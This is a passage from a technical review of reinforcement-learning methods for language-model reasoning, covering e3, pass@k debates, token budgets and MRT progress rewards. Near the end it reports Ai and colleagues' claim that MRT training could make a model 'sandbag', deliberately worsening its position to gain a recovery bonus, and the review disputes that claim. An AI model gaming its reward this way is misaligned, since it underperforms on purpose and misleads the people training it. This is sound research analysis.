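The later shortening is a reason for caution about the two-loop account. The correct action never changes in this experiment, so the policy eventually goes straight to it, like the lever-puller whose left lever always gave the reward. Setlur and colleagues didn't see this second phase in their language models, and they attribute this to shortcuts being much harder to find in real problems.

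The mechanism also depends on small samples. For a single problem, ignoring clipping and weighting by length, making right responses more likely has the same average effect as making wrong ones less likely, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Masking the failures should therefore shrink the average update without changing its direction. But a training group contains only a few responses, and the right ones may include no example of continuing after a mistake. The failed responses then provide the only signal against stopping early.

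### Countdown, multiplication and masked failures

Setlur and colleagues tested the role of checking with Llama-3.2-3B on two tasks. For Countdown, they started from a version of the model that Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues had fine-tuned. The other task was multiplying two five-digit numbers, where the whole product can be checked only by repeating the multiplication or by dividing. They then created a third case by fine-tuning the model on correct multiplications written by larger models, which were told to verify each step where possible and mark it "Check:".

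| Task | Effect of a larger training budget | Effect of more tokens in use |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Accuracy and length rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens | Steady gains at 8 to 16 times the training budget |
| Multiplication | Accuracy levelled off after 2,048 tokens | A gain of at most 2 per cent with 16 times the tokens |
| Multiplication with checks | Responses grew longer | Clear gains beyond the training budget |

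The same arithmetic gave different results once the model had learned to verify its steps, as the mechanism predicts. However, the worked examples came from stronger models and could also have taught Llama to multiply better or to write longer responses. Gandhi and colleagues had tested for such effects by priming their model with filler text and with wrong solutions, but the multiplication experiment had no equivalent test.

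On Countdown, masking the negative gradient stopped the growth in response length and in attempts per response, and lowered accuracy. The masked model also tried fewer distinct equations during training. On plain multiplication, the masked and unmasked models made about the same number of checks. On multiplication with checks, the number of checks grew only with the negative gradient. Learning from failures and an existing ability to verify therefore both seem to matter, since the negative gradient lengthened the search only in a model that could already verify.

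On competition mathematics, masked models given a larger budget more often ended in a loop of repeated text. Setlur and colleagues also looked at problems that QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, had failed to solve in 32 tries. On these problems, doubling the token budget widened the unmasked model's lead.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training two Qwen models on wrong answers alone raised pass@k for every k up to 256. Reinforcing only correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at higher k. This supports the claim that training on failures preserves variety. It doesn't test whether failures lengthen the search within a response, because pass@k is measured across separate responses.

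### Matching the token budget to the problems

A long search can earn a reward only if it finishes within the token budget. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on easy mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, it did best at 4,000 tokens, but its performance did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000. Responses that would have succeeded with more tokens were cut off and counted as failures, so training discouraged them. A limit of 16,000 caused a different problem, because a single reward at the end of such a long response is a very noisy signal. The resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a limit of 8,000.

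With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a model trained on easy, medium and hard problems together scored 58.9 per cent on a test set of the same mixture, while one trained only on easy problems scored 54.3. But on AIME 2025, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model trained only on easy problems did best, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. Training on hard problems at 8,000 tokens had mostly taught the model to stop searching early.

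Setlur and colleagues therefore raise problem difficulty and the token budget together. At each stage, they choose the smallest budget at which doubling it would improve the current model's accuracy by no more than a factor of 1.2. This leaves room for most of the model's successful responses and keeps the training signal as clean as possible. They trained their main model on easy problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with 16,000.

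Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, measured the damage an unsuitable limit can do. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, although the untrained model never finished an AIME problem within that length. The trained model was 34.8 points more accurate than the original at 4,000 tokens but 30.2 points less accurate at 64,000, where it wrote about 5,000 tokens on average and the original wrote about 27,000. All 18 mathematics runs, on three families of models, showed such a reversal. Deleting the trained model's ending and adding "Wait", up to four times, didn't raise its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens, so it hadn't merely learned to stop early.

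Easier training problems did less harm. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, training on a set of school arithmetic problems produced a gain of 11.6 points at the limit and a loss of 6.8 at 64,000, while the competition problems produced a gain of 41.3 and a loss of 22.3. This agrees with the warning in *e3* but limits its main claim, because reinforcement lengthens the search only when long attempts have time to succeed. Otherwise, the same penalty on failures shortens it. Zavidnyi and colleagues reproduced the effect by supervised training on artificially shortened chains of thought, so it isn't peculiar to reinforcement.

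Training with a higher token limit than seems necessary can still improve accuracy on unfamiliar problems. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied the limit and found no clear improvement above 256 tokens on problems like those in training. On unfamiliar problems, accuracy kept rising with the limit, even when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test.

### The 1.7-billion-parameter model

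Setlur and colleagues applied the full recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, which was already a reasoning model. They tested it on AIME 2025 and on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table gives pass@k in per cent.

| k | AIME, before | AIME, after | HMMT, before | HMMT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5 | 43.8 | 22.2 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 51.1 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| 8 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
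| 32 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 54.9 | 56.1 |

The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit. At its best on AIME, it was more than 8 points ahead of any other model under 2 billion parameters, and it beat s1.1-32B, a model almost twenty times its size. Letting it continue on its own also worked better than forcing it to continue by adding "Wait".

The evidence for extrapolation is weaker than the factor of two suggests. A footnote in *e3* mentions that Qwen3's original post-training had used outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, so the extra tokens exceeded the limit of the new training but stayed within lengths that the earlier training had covered. The Countdown experiments, with budgets up to 16 times the training limit, are better evidence that a learned search can continue past that limit, though on a much simpler task.

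### Yue and colleagues on large numbers of samples

The rows for larger k bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement only sharpens a model or leads it to discover new solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that a base model's average score hides problems it solves only rarely, so they gave base models and their trained versions many tries at each problem.

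Their comparison covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt and sampling settings, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

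An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent. With 128 tries at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the base models' success. They read the solutions to school arithmetic problems that a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Raising the trained models' sampling temperature to restore the variety of their output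 didn't close the gap.

They also argue that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. As evidence, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The base model gave the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own more typical ones. But this test used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem. It also averages over tokens, so it shows that the base model assigns reasonable probability to each step given the preceding text, but the base model might still very rarely produce the whole sequence.

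By contrast, a Qwen model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher's examples can extend what a model can solve, whereas the outcome-reward training they examined did not.

### The reply and the studies of 2026

Setlur and Kumar accept much of this. In earlier work with outcome reward on a standard set of mathematics problems, they also found that trained models rarely solved problems the base model had failed after many tries. They attribute such results to narrow data and short budgets. That description fits the training runs of Yue and colleagues, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the mathematics models they took from SimpleRL-Zoo, which were trained on two standard problem sets. DeepCoder-14B is harder to explain this way, because Yue and colleagues let it write 32,000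 tokens on programming problems and report the same trend.

The improvement in pass@32 is the main evidence from *e3* that reinforcement can do more than sharpen. It is only 2.0 points on AIME 2025, less than one of the 30 problems, and 1.2 points on HMMT. The model's lead on AIME also shrinks from 8.3 points at k = 1 to 2.0 at k = 32, and many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found came at higher k. Setlur and colleagues stopped at k = 32 because a reliable estimate at higher k would have needed more than 2,048 samples per problem. Their result shows that the recipe avoids the early loss of coverage, but it doesn't show what happens at k = 256.

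Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question what a fall in pass@256 means. If each response to a problem is right with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that succeeds once in eight tries has an estimated q of 1/8, which puts its estimated pass@256 on that problem at almost exactly 100 per cent. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise that figure, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions and so lower pass@256 on other problems.

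In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries did become solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Every sampled answer to those problems was wrong, so the updates could only have worked by making wrong answers less likely. This is stronger evidence for the value of the negative gradient than the pass@32 result, although ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing from those groups of answers.

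The effect of reinforcement also depends on the model's starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when reinforcement followed supervised training on solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) varied how likely a model was to write a particular film quotation before reinforcement began. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that initially wrote it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so after a long plateau, but one that started at about 0.5 per cent never did. When partial resemblance earned a reward, models could learn the quotation from a starting probability near zero. The all-or-nothing reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself,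 therefore accounts for part of the limit on new behaviour.

A teacher can supply the missing successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, trained it on a few teacher-written solutions to them, and then used GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than at the start, whereas ordinary reinforcement had lowered it by 0.5 points. The solutions came from outside the model and deliberately included reflection and several approaches, so the result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about teachers but doesn't show that models discover such reasoning from reward alone.

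Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a small Qwen model was shown. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers, where some problems are easiest to solve by working forwards and others by working backwards. After supervised training on problems with two to five steps, they trained the model with outcome reward on problems with six to nine. A model shown both strategies learned to match them to the problems and exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Models shown only one levelled off at about 60 per cent (forwards) or 50 per cent (backwards), and none developed the other. Reinforcement made a known strategy more reliable on longer problems. But each solution is a fixed calculation with little use for trial and error, so the experiment is better evidence about how models choose a strategy than about how they search for one.

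### What pass@k can show about a learned search

The pᵏ model shows why this dispute can't settle whether training produced an inner loop. Suppose a policy makes one attempt per response and is right 20 per cent of the time, and training turns it into one that makes eight checked attempts per response. Its pass@1 rises to 83 per cent, the same as the old policy's pass@8. At k = 256, both policies are close to 100 per cent, so the comparison shows no difference even though training has created a search procedure.

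Finding that a base model can eventually solve everything its trained version solves is therefore compatible with a learned search. The trained policy has learned to pick out the right attempt itself, whereas pass@k relies on an outside checker. Pass@k doesn't distinguish this from training that only makes the right answer more likely on the first attempt. It also doesn't hold computation equal, because a long response containing eight attempts counts as one sample. In the runs of Yue and colleagues, the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with all six algorithms, so most of the possible gain from better selection had not been achieved.

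A rise at large k is equally ambiguous. It shows that the model can solve more problems within k samples, but better arithmetic or more varied first attempts could produce it without the model making any use of failed attempts. Zero successes in 256 tries also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since one that succeeds once in a thousand tries would still have a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw a small model's pass@256 on school arithmetic rise from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent and still interpreted the training as sharpening. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, and these did about equally well at every stage. If that result holds more widely, reinforcement may lead a model to make more use of its ability to notice mistakes without improving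 that ability.

To find an inner loop, researchers have to examine how the attempts within a response affect one another. In Countdown, Setlur and colleagues measured how the probability of each attempt depended on the ones before it. As training went on, the latest attempt had more influence on the next, and the model became less likely to repeat what it had just tried. Independent attempts, as in the pᵏ model, would show neither change, so this is direct evidence that failed attempts had begun to guide later ones.

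The search can still be very inefficient. In one response printed in the paper, the model has to make 466 from 37, 14, 65, 56 and 61. It adds all five numbers seven times, in various orders, and gets 233 every time, before it finds that 37 × 14 − 56 + 65 − 61 = 466.

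## Meta reinforcement fine-tuning: a reward for progress within the chain of thought

An outcome reward gives the seven repeated sums in that Countdown response as much credit as the step that reached 466. Qu and colleagues, who formalized the meta-RL account of reasoning, designed meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) to distinguish between such steps. MRT estimates how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop at given points in its chain of thought, and gives a bonus to text that raises this chance.

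### Making the model answer early

The method first needs a way to divide a chain of thought into episodes. When Qu and colleagues analysed existing models, they started a new episode whenever a step began with a phrase that interrupts the reasoning, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But let me double-check". Each episode had to contain at least three steps, so that several short interjections in a row didn't each count as one.

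Most episodes end without an answer, so their value can't be observed directly. To estimate it, the researchers use a second policy, μ, which they call the meta-prover. In their experiments, μ is the same model, but they cut off its text after an episode and add a passage that begins "Time is up" and tells it to answer from what it already has. They sample several answers and use the share that are correct to estimate the chance of success at that point.

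One of the paper's examples asks for the probability that x is greater than 2y when a point is picked at random from a rectangle 2,008 wide and 2,009 high. The model revises the shape of the region twice and sets up an integral, but the chain of thought is cut off before the model evaluates it. When forced to answer at that point, the model evaluates the integral and correctly gives 502/2009. So μ can finish a calculation that the chain of thought has only set up, and an episode can be valuable without containing an answer.

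These estimates give a formula for cumulative regret over k episodes:

regret = E[(J₁* − J₁) + (J₂* − J₂) + … + (J_k* − J_k)]

Jⱼ is the chance that μ answers correctly after episode j. Jⱼ* is the same chance for the best policy that fine-tuning could produce from the base model, given j episodes. E is the average over the chains of thought the model writes. Nobody knows the best policy, so for their measurements Qu and colleagues substitute one that is always right after a single episode, which makes every Jⱼ* equal to 1.

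Suppose a model has a 0.1 chance of success before it starts thinking, and chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 after its first four episodes. Its regret against the perfect comparator is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.3. A model that reached 0.7 in its first episode and stayed there would have a regret of 1.2, although both finish with the same chance of success. Regret therefore depends on when the improvement comes as well as how large it is.

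### Long traces that stop improving

Before any training, Qu and colleagues used forced answers to examine DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They sampled four responses to each of 40 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and cut each response after every fifth episode. At each cut they sampled eight immediate answers. They also ran the test on the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

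Accuracy rose with each additional episode of thinking in responses with 6 to 10 episodes, but in responses with 41 to 45 it stopped rising and sometimes fell. Stopping these longer responses early and taking the most common of several immediate answers often did better than letting them continue. Qu and colleagues find this surprising, because the model could carry out such a vote within a long chain of thought without any new knowledge. They conclude that outcome reward doesn't teach models to make steady progress.

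The experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly. DeepSeek made the model they examined by supervised training of a Qwen model on chains of thought written by R1, not by reinforcement, so its habits could reflect the limits of imitation as much as those of outcome reward. The number of episodes also depends on the problem, since a model writes 45 episodes mainly when it is stuck. A response with more than 40 episodes within the token limit averages under 200 tokens per episode, which suggests rapid switching between ideas. The comparison with majority voting is stronger evidence, because voting starts from the same partial responses, which keeps the difficulty the same. A second comparison, with an ordinary model that answers directly, is less fair because the plots give that model's pass@k for up to 32 answers, while the reasoning model gets only one.

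In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test that included DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model trained by outcome reward. They had it divide its reasoning on 4,428 Omni-MATH problems into as many as 30 marked episodes and forced an answer after each. Accuracy peaked at about 16 to 20 episodes and then declined. On the easiest problems, it had dropped by more than 5 per cent by the twentieth episode. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model they also tested behaved in much the same way, so the loss of progress isn't unique to distillation.

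### What the progress reward adds up to

Qu and colleagues say that they can't minimise regret directly because they don't know the best policy. As a substitute they use a progress reward, the change in the chance of success that an episode brings:

progress of episode j = Jⱼ − Jⱼ₋₁

The training objective is the average outcome reward plus α times the average sum of the progress rewards, where α sets the strength of the bonus. The version published at the ICML conference, *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), calls the bonus "information gain". An episode only has to make the model more likely to answer correctly, whereas a second attempt in SCoRe has to contain a better solution than the first.

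The table compares the worked example with the model that improves at once.

| | Start | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual: chance of success | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| Gradual: shortfall from 1 | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Gradual: progress | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Immediate: chance of success | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
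| Immediate: shortfall from 1 | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Immediate: progress | | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two models have very different regrets but the same total progress. When progress is summed along one chain of thought, the intermediate chances cancel, leaving only the final chance minus the initial one. The summed bonus therefore can't make a model prefer early progress to late. The initial chance is fixed before the model writes anything, and outcome reward already favours a high final chance. If the model's own final answer is as reliable as a forced one, adding the summed bonus amounts to multiplying the outcome reward by 1 + α.

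Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SHAPE* that MRT's bonus telescopes. They build their own method on potential-based reward shaping, which supplements the ordinary reward with the change in some measure of how promising a state is. This can speed up learning without changing the best policy. Qu and colleagues' progress reward, as they define it for a single episode, also has this form.

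The unknown comparator is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Jⱼ* doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. Raising the sum of the Jⱼ is therefore enough to reduce the regret, although measuring the regret still requires the comparator. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) does roughly this by rewarding the answers a model gives when its thinking is truncated at various lengths. In an ablation, this reward improved both the average accuracy over four budgets from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens and the accuracy at 8,000 alone, and it shortened the thinking. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) combines this kind of reward with one for progress between successive truncation points.

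### Contexts from an earlier checkpoint

MRT's objective avoids the cancellation because of how it samples text. The model in training generates only the episode that earns the bonus. Everything before that episode comes from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model. Qu and colleagues chose this partly for stability and partly because it suits existing training code, but it also changes what the model learns from the bonus.

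In the worked example, the second episode raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4. Along a single chain of thought, this gain leaves less room for later ones, because the third episode's progress is measured from 0.4. When the contexts come from the checkpoint, the third episode starts from text that the model in training didn't write, so a gain in the second episode doesn't reduce the room for later gains. The training then pushes every episode to raise the chance of success as soon as it can, which is much closer to reducing regret.

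The progress bonus also ignores delayed benefits. The third episode gets no progress reward, even if it made the fourth episode's gain of 0.3 possible. A method that fully minimised regret would also credit each episode for its effect on all later chances of success. The bonus here resembles MR-Search with γ set to 0, in that an early attempt gets no credit for a later success. Only the outcome reward, which covers the whole response, can still reinforce an exploratory episode that doesn't help immediately. The choice of α therefore matters more than the telescoping formula suggests, because a large bonus favours quick gains over preparation.

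### The versions built on STaR and GRPO

Qu and colleagues built one version of MRT on STaR, in which a model trains on its own successful attempts. The model writes a chain of thought, which the algorithm cuts after each episode. It estimates the chance of success at each cut by forcing the model to answer there. For each chain, the algorithm keeps the part up to the point where total progress is highest, adds a forced answer, and discards the example if that answer is wrong. The model trains on the remaining examples, and the process repeats.

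The telescoping is useful here. Because total progress up to a cut equals the chance of success there minus a constant, the algorithm simply keeps each chain up to its most promising point. In the worked example it would keep all four episodes, but if a fifth lowered the chance to 0.5, it would cut that one off. The model thus sees examples of stopping before further thought does harm. (The printed pseudocode instead selects the episode with the largest single gain, which could cut a chain much earlier.)

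The version built on GRPO works as follows.

1. An earlier checkpoint begins a chain of thought, and the algorithm cuts it after a randomly chosen number of episodes.
2. The current model writes several continuations from the cut, each ending in an answer.
3. In a further set of samples, the model has to answer immediately at the cut. The share of right answers, Φ, is the chance of success there.
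4. Each continuation earns its outcome reward r plus the progress bonus, and GRPO updates the weights.

The bonus now treats everything after the cut as one long episode. As Ai and colleagues read it, a continuation's total reward is r + α(r − Φ). All continuations of one cut share the same Φ, which is fixed before the model writes them. Subtracting it changes the size of individual updates but not their average direction, as with the group mean in ordinary GRPO. So this bonus, too, does little more than scale up the outcome reward.

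Any benefit must then come from elsewhere in the procedure. One possible source is the random cuts, which give the model practice in finishing from many partial attempts, including poor ones. Ordinary GRPO gives this practice only when a response happens to include such an attempt. The other possible source is a comparison between thinking further and stopping. Qu and colleagues describe splitting the samples at each cut evenly between the two and normalising their rewards together. Suppose immediate answers are right 40 per cent of the time and continuations 70 per cent. The mean reward of the mixed group is 0.55, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, continuing has an average advantage of +0.15 and stopping −0.15. If further thought lowered the chance of success, the signs would be reversed. A group made up only of continuations can't give this signal, because its average advantage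 is zero. But the pseudocode uses the immediate answers only to compute the bonus, and it is unclear from the paper which arrangement produced the results.

Qu and colleagues also tried both versions in a second setting, where the episodes have a fixed form. A Llama model solves a problem, looks for an error, returns to an earlier step and rewrites the solution from there. The untrained models hardly ever backtracked meaningfully, so the researchers first trained them on worked examples, much as Gandhi and colleagues had primed Llama for Countdown. The best examples returned to a step from which success was likely. Examples that joined an arbitrary wrong solution to a right one were harder for the model to learn.

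### Gains of about a point

The main tests of the GRPO version used two 1.5-billion-parameter models that could already write long chains of thought. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, previously trained with outcome rewards on 40,000 problems, was trained further on 919 past AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on 4,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks, with 20 samples per problem.

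| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 50.8 | Not reported |
| MRT | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues summarise these results as a "2-3x" improvement over outcome-reward training. This factor is the ratio of MRT's accuracy gain to GRPO's. On DeepScaleR, MRT added 1.4 points and GRPO added 0.5. On the distilled model, MRT added 2.2 and GRPO added 1.1. MRT's final accuracy was therefore 0.9 and 1.1 points higher, or about 2 per cent in relative terms. Because the gains are so small, the ratio is also sensitive to small changes in them. If GRPO had gained 0.2 points more on DeepScaleR and MRT 0.2 less, the ratio would have fallen from 2.8 to 1.7.

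Qu and colleagues rightly say that large gains are hard to obtain from models that have already had this much training. They call the difference statistically significant, but the table has no error bars, and taking 20 samples per problem doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The gains were also uneven. On DeepScaleR, MRT beat GRPO by 2.7 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.4 on AIME 2025, and it trailed by half a point on Minerva. On AMC 2023, an easier competition outside the narrow AIME training set, GRPO lowered the starting model's score by 1.5 points, while MRT left it unchanged.

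The length penalty shortened responses but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average and by 6.4 points on AIME 2025. Such a penalty applies to every token, including those in a search that is making progress. MRT, by contrast, shortens responses slightly while raising accuracy.

### Fewer tokens, and more than the training budget

To measure efficiency, Qu and colleagues drew up to ten responses to each problem, took the most common answer, and plotted its accuracy against the total tokens used. MRT matched the base model's accuracy with a fifth of the tokens on AIME 2024 and about a quarter on MATH. It needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO. In the backtracking setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with MRT used 1.6 times fewer tokens than the same model trained with GRPO.

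Most of the fivefold saving relative to the base model must come from needing fewer responses rather than from shorter chains of thought. If one response from the trained model is as accurate as a vote over five from the base model, the saving is fivefold even when every response has the same length. During training on AIME problems, responses averaged around 5,000 tokens with both MRT and GRPO, and MRT's were only a little shorter.

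Qu and colleagues also tested budgets beyond the 16,000 tokens they say they used in training. When a model tried to stop thinking, they appended "Wait" or a similar phrase, up to eight times, and plotted regret for budgets as large as 32,768 tokens. MRT had the lowest regret throughout. But they divide total regret by the budget, so each value is an average over all the tokens up to that point. A model that is ahead at 16,000 tokens therefore keeps much of its lead at 32,000 even if neither model improves in between.

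The accuracies, reported in an appendix, are less favourable. In the GRPO version, MRT began with higher accuracy, but Qu and colleagues write that "all approaches extrapolate similarly". The STaR version gives better evidence. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, MRT did better than ordinary STaR at two, four and six extensions, then dipped at eight, while ordinary STaR lost accuracy throughout. The training limit is somewhat uncertain, because the GRPO version's listed settings give a maximum of 24,576 tokens, which would put part of the tested range within the limit.

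Regret may also help to explain why raising the token budget in stages, as in *e3*, works. DeepScaleR was trained first with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then with 16,000. Qu and colleagues found that the first-stage checkpoint had lower regret at nearly every budget. They infer that a short budget at the start encourages progress without an explicit bonus. The lower regret is consistent with this, but a model trained to finish within 8,000 tokens would probably reach its answers sooner anyway.

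### Other groups' results with the progress reward

Two groups have since compared versions of MRT with GRPO, using both as baselines for their own methods. Ai and colleagues trained three models with limits of 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian alternative, adds a progress reward for every 128 tokens in its version of MRT and averages over three training runs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The two groups used different benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

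| Base model | Tested in | GRPO | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Ai and colleagues | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Ai and colleagues | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ai and colleagues | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | *Beyond Markovian* | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | *Beyond Markovian* | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | *Beyond Markovian* | 58.9 | 58.7 |

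The progress reward scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher on three models and 0.2 lower on the other three. The original advantage on DeepScaleR appeared again, but the one on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did not. Neither experiment is an exact replication. Ai and colleagues describe a form of MRT that gives each segment of a response its own credit, whereas the original cuts each response once and gives the bonus at the end. *Beyond Markovian* limited responses to 1,024 tokens, far too short for the long traces MRT was meant to improve. Both groups were also promoting a new method, so they had less reason to tune MRT.

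The token savings held up better. In the tests by Ai and colleagues, models trained with MRT used 24, 22 and 14 per cent fewer tokens per response than those trained with GRPO, in the order of the table. Fewer of their responses repeated themselves until they reached the 32,768-token limit. Shorter responses with little or no change in accuracy are about what one would expect if MRT mostly teaches a model when to stop.

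*SHAPE* changes the bonus so that it no longer telescopes. Ai and colleagues multiply the chance of success after each segment by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer, then subtract the chance before it. With the factor at 0.9 throughout, the four episodes of the worked example earn 0.08, 0.16, −0.04 and 0.23. The third episode, which made no progress, now earns a negative bonus, and the penalty would have been larger if the chance of success had already been higher. Models trained this way were about 3 points more accurate than models trained with GRPO and used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens. When Ai and colleagues let the factor fall as low as 0.7, responses became even shorter but accuracy fell, because the penalty could then outweigh real progress.

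They also argue that MRT encourages "sandbagging", meaning that a model might put itself in a poor position on purpose to earn a large bonus for recovering. As evidence, they report that steps that lowered the chance of success spiked erratically late in MRT training but declined steadily under SHAPE. However, their own formula doesn't create this incentive. It credits each segment only with its own bonus, so a segment that lowers the chance of success gains nothing from a later recovery. SCoRe blocks a similar exploit in the same way. The spikes show that training had become less stable, but not that the model was gaining reward from its setbacks.

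Wang, Qiang and colleagues replace the forced answers with a reward that estimates how much each episode would change the model's parameters in a way that helps it fit the correct answer. The reward includes a penalty for excessive change. They report about 2 per cent higher accuracy than earlier methods that reward intermediate steps, including MRT, and 1.3 times their efficiency.

### Paying for the estimates

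Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether an immediate best guess is the right way to judge a partial chain of thought. They also found that their base models used only a narrow range of strategies, which leaves few alternatives for a progress reward to distinguish. Giving the whole bonus at the end makes the updates noisier than giving it after each episode, but giving it after each episode requires sampling branches from many points. MRT also takes more computation to train than outcome reward does. Qu and colleagues believed MRT would still perform better if both methods used the same total computation, but they left that test to others.

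Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran such a test on a related reward. They cut each response at five fixed positions, sampled four continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of success, and rewarded each segment with the change in that estimate. After equal numbers of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 points more accurate with this reward than with GRPO. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of the tokens generated. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates to the other method's 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, its lead was 7.8 points. Using a single continuation per cut reduced these leads to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

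MRT should take less compute than this, because it asks for immediate answers instead of complete continuations and, in the GRPO version, cuts each response only once. Ai and colleagues limited their forced answers to about 16 tokens, and training with eight segments took only 1.17 times as long as with one. But an answer that short can't finish a half-completed integral, so it measures something narrower than the original μ did. Qu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,096 tokens for a forced answer when they diagnosed long traces. With more tokens after the cut, μ can better detect useful preparation, but each estimate takes more compute.

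## Does outcome reward give any reason to reflect? The Bayes-adaptive objection

A progress reward favours stretches of thought that bring the model closer to the answer, but it assumes that several stretches are worth having. Shenao Zhang and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Beyond Markovian* (May 2025, revised December 2025). They argue that when every training problem has a known answer, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to make an attempt, find it wrong and try another. In their view, the model has a reason to do this only if training makes it act under uncertainty about which answer is right.

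### The best policy when the answer is known

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), with states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Ghosh and colleagues cite the classical result that no policy for an MDP, even one that uses the full history, can earn more reward than the best policy that uses only the current state and always takes the same action in that state.

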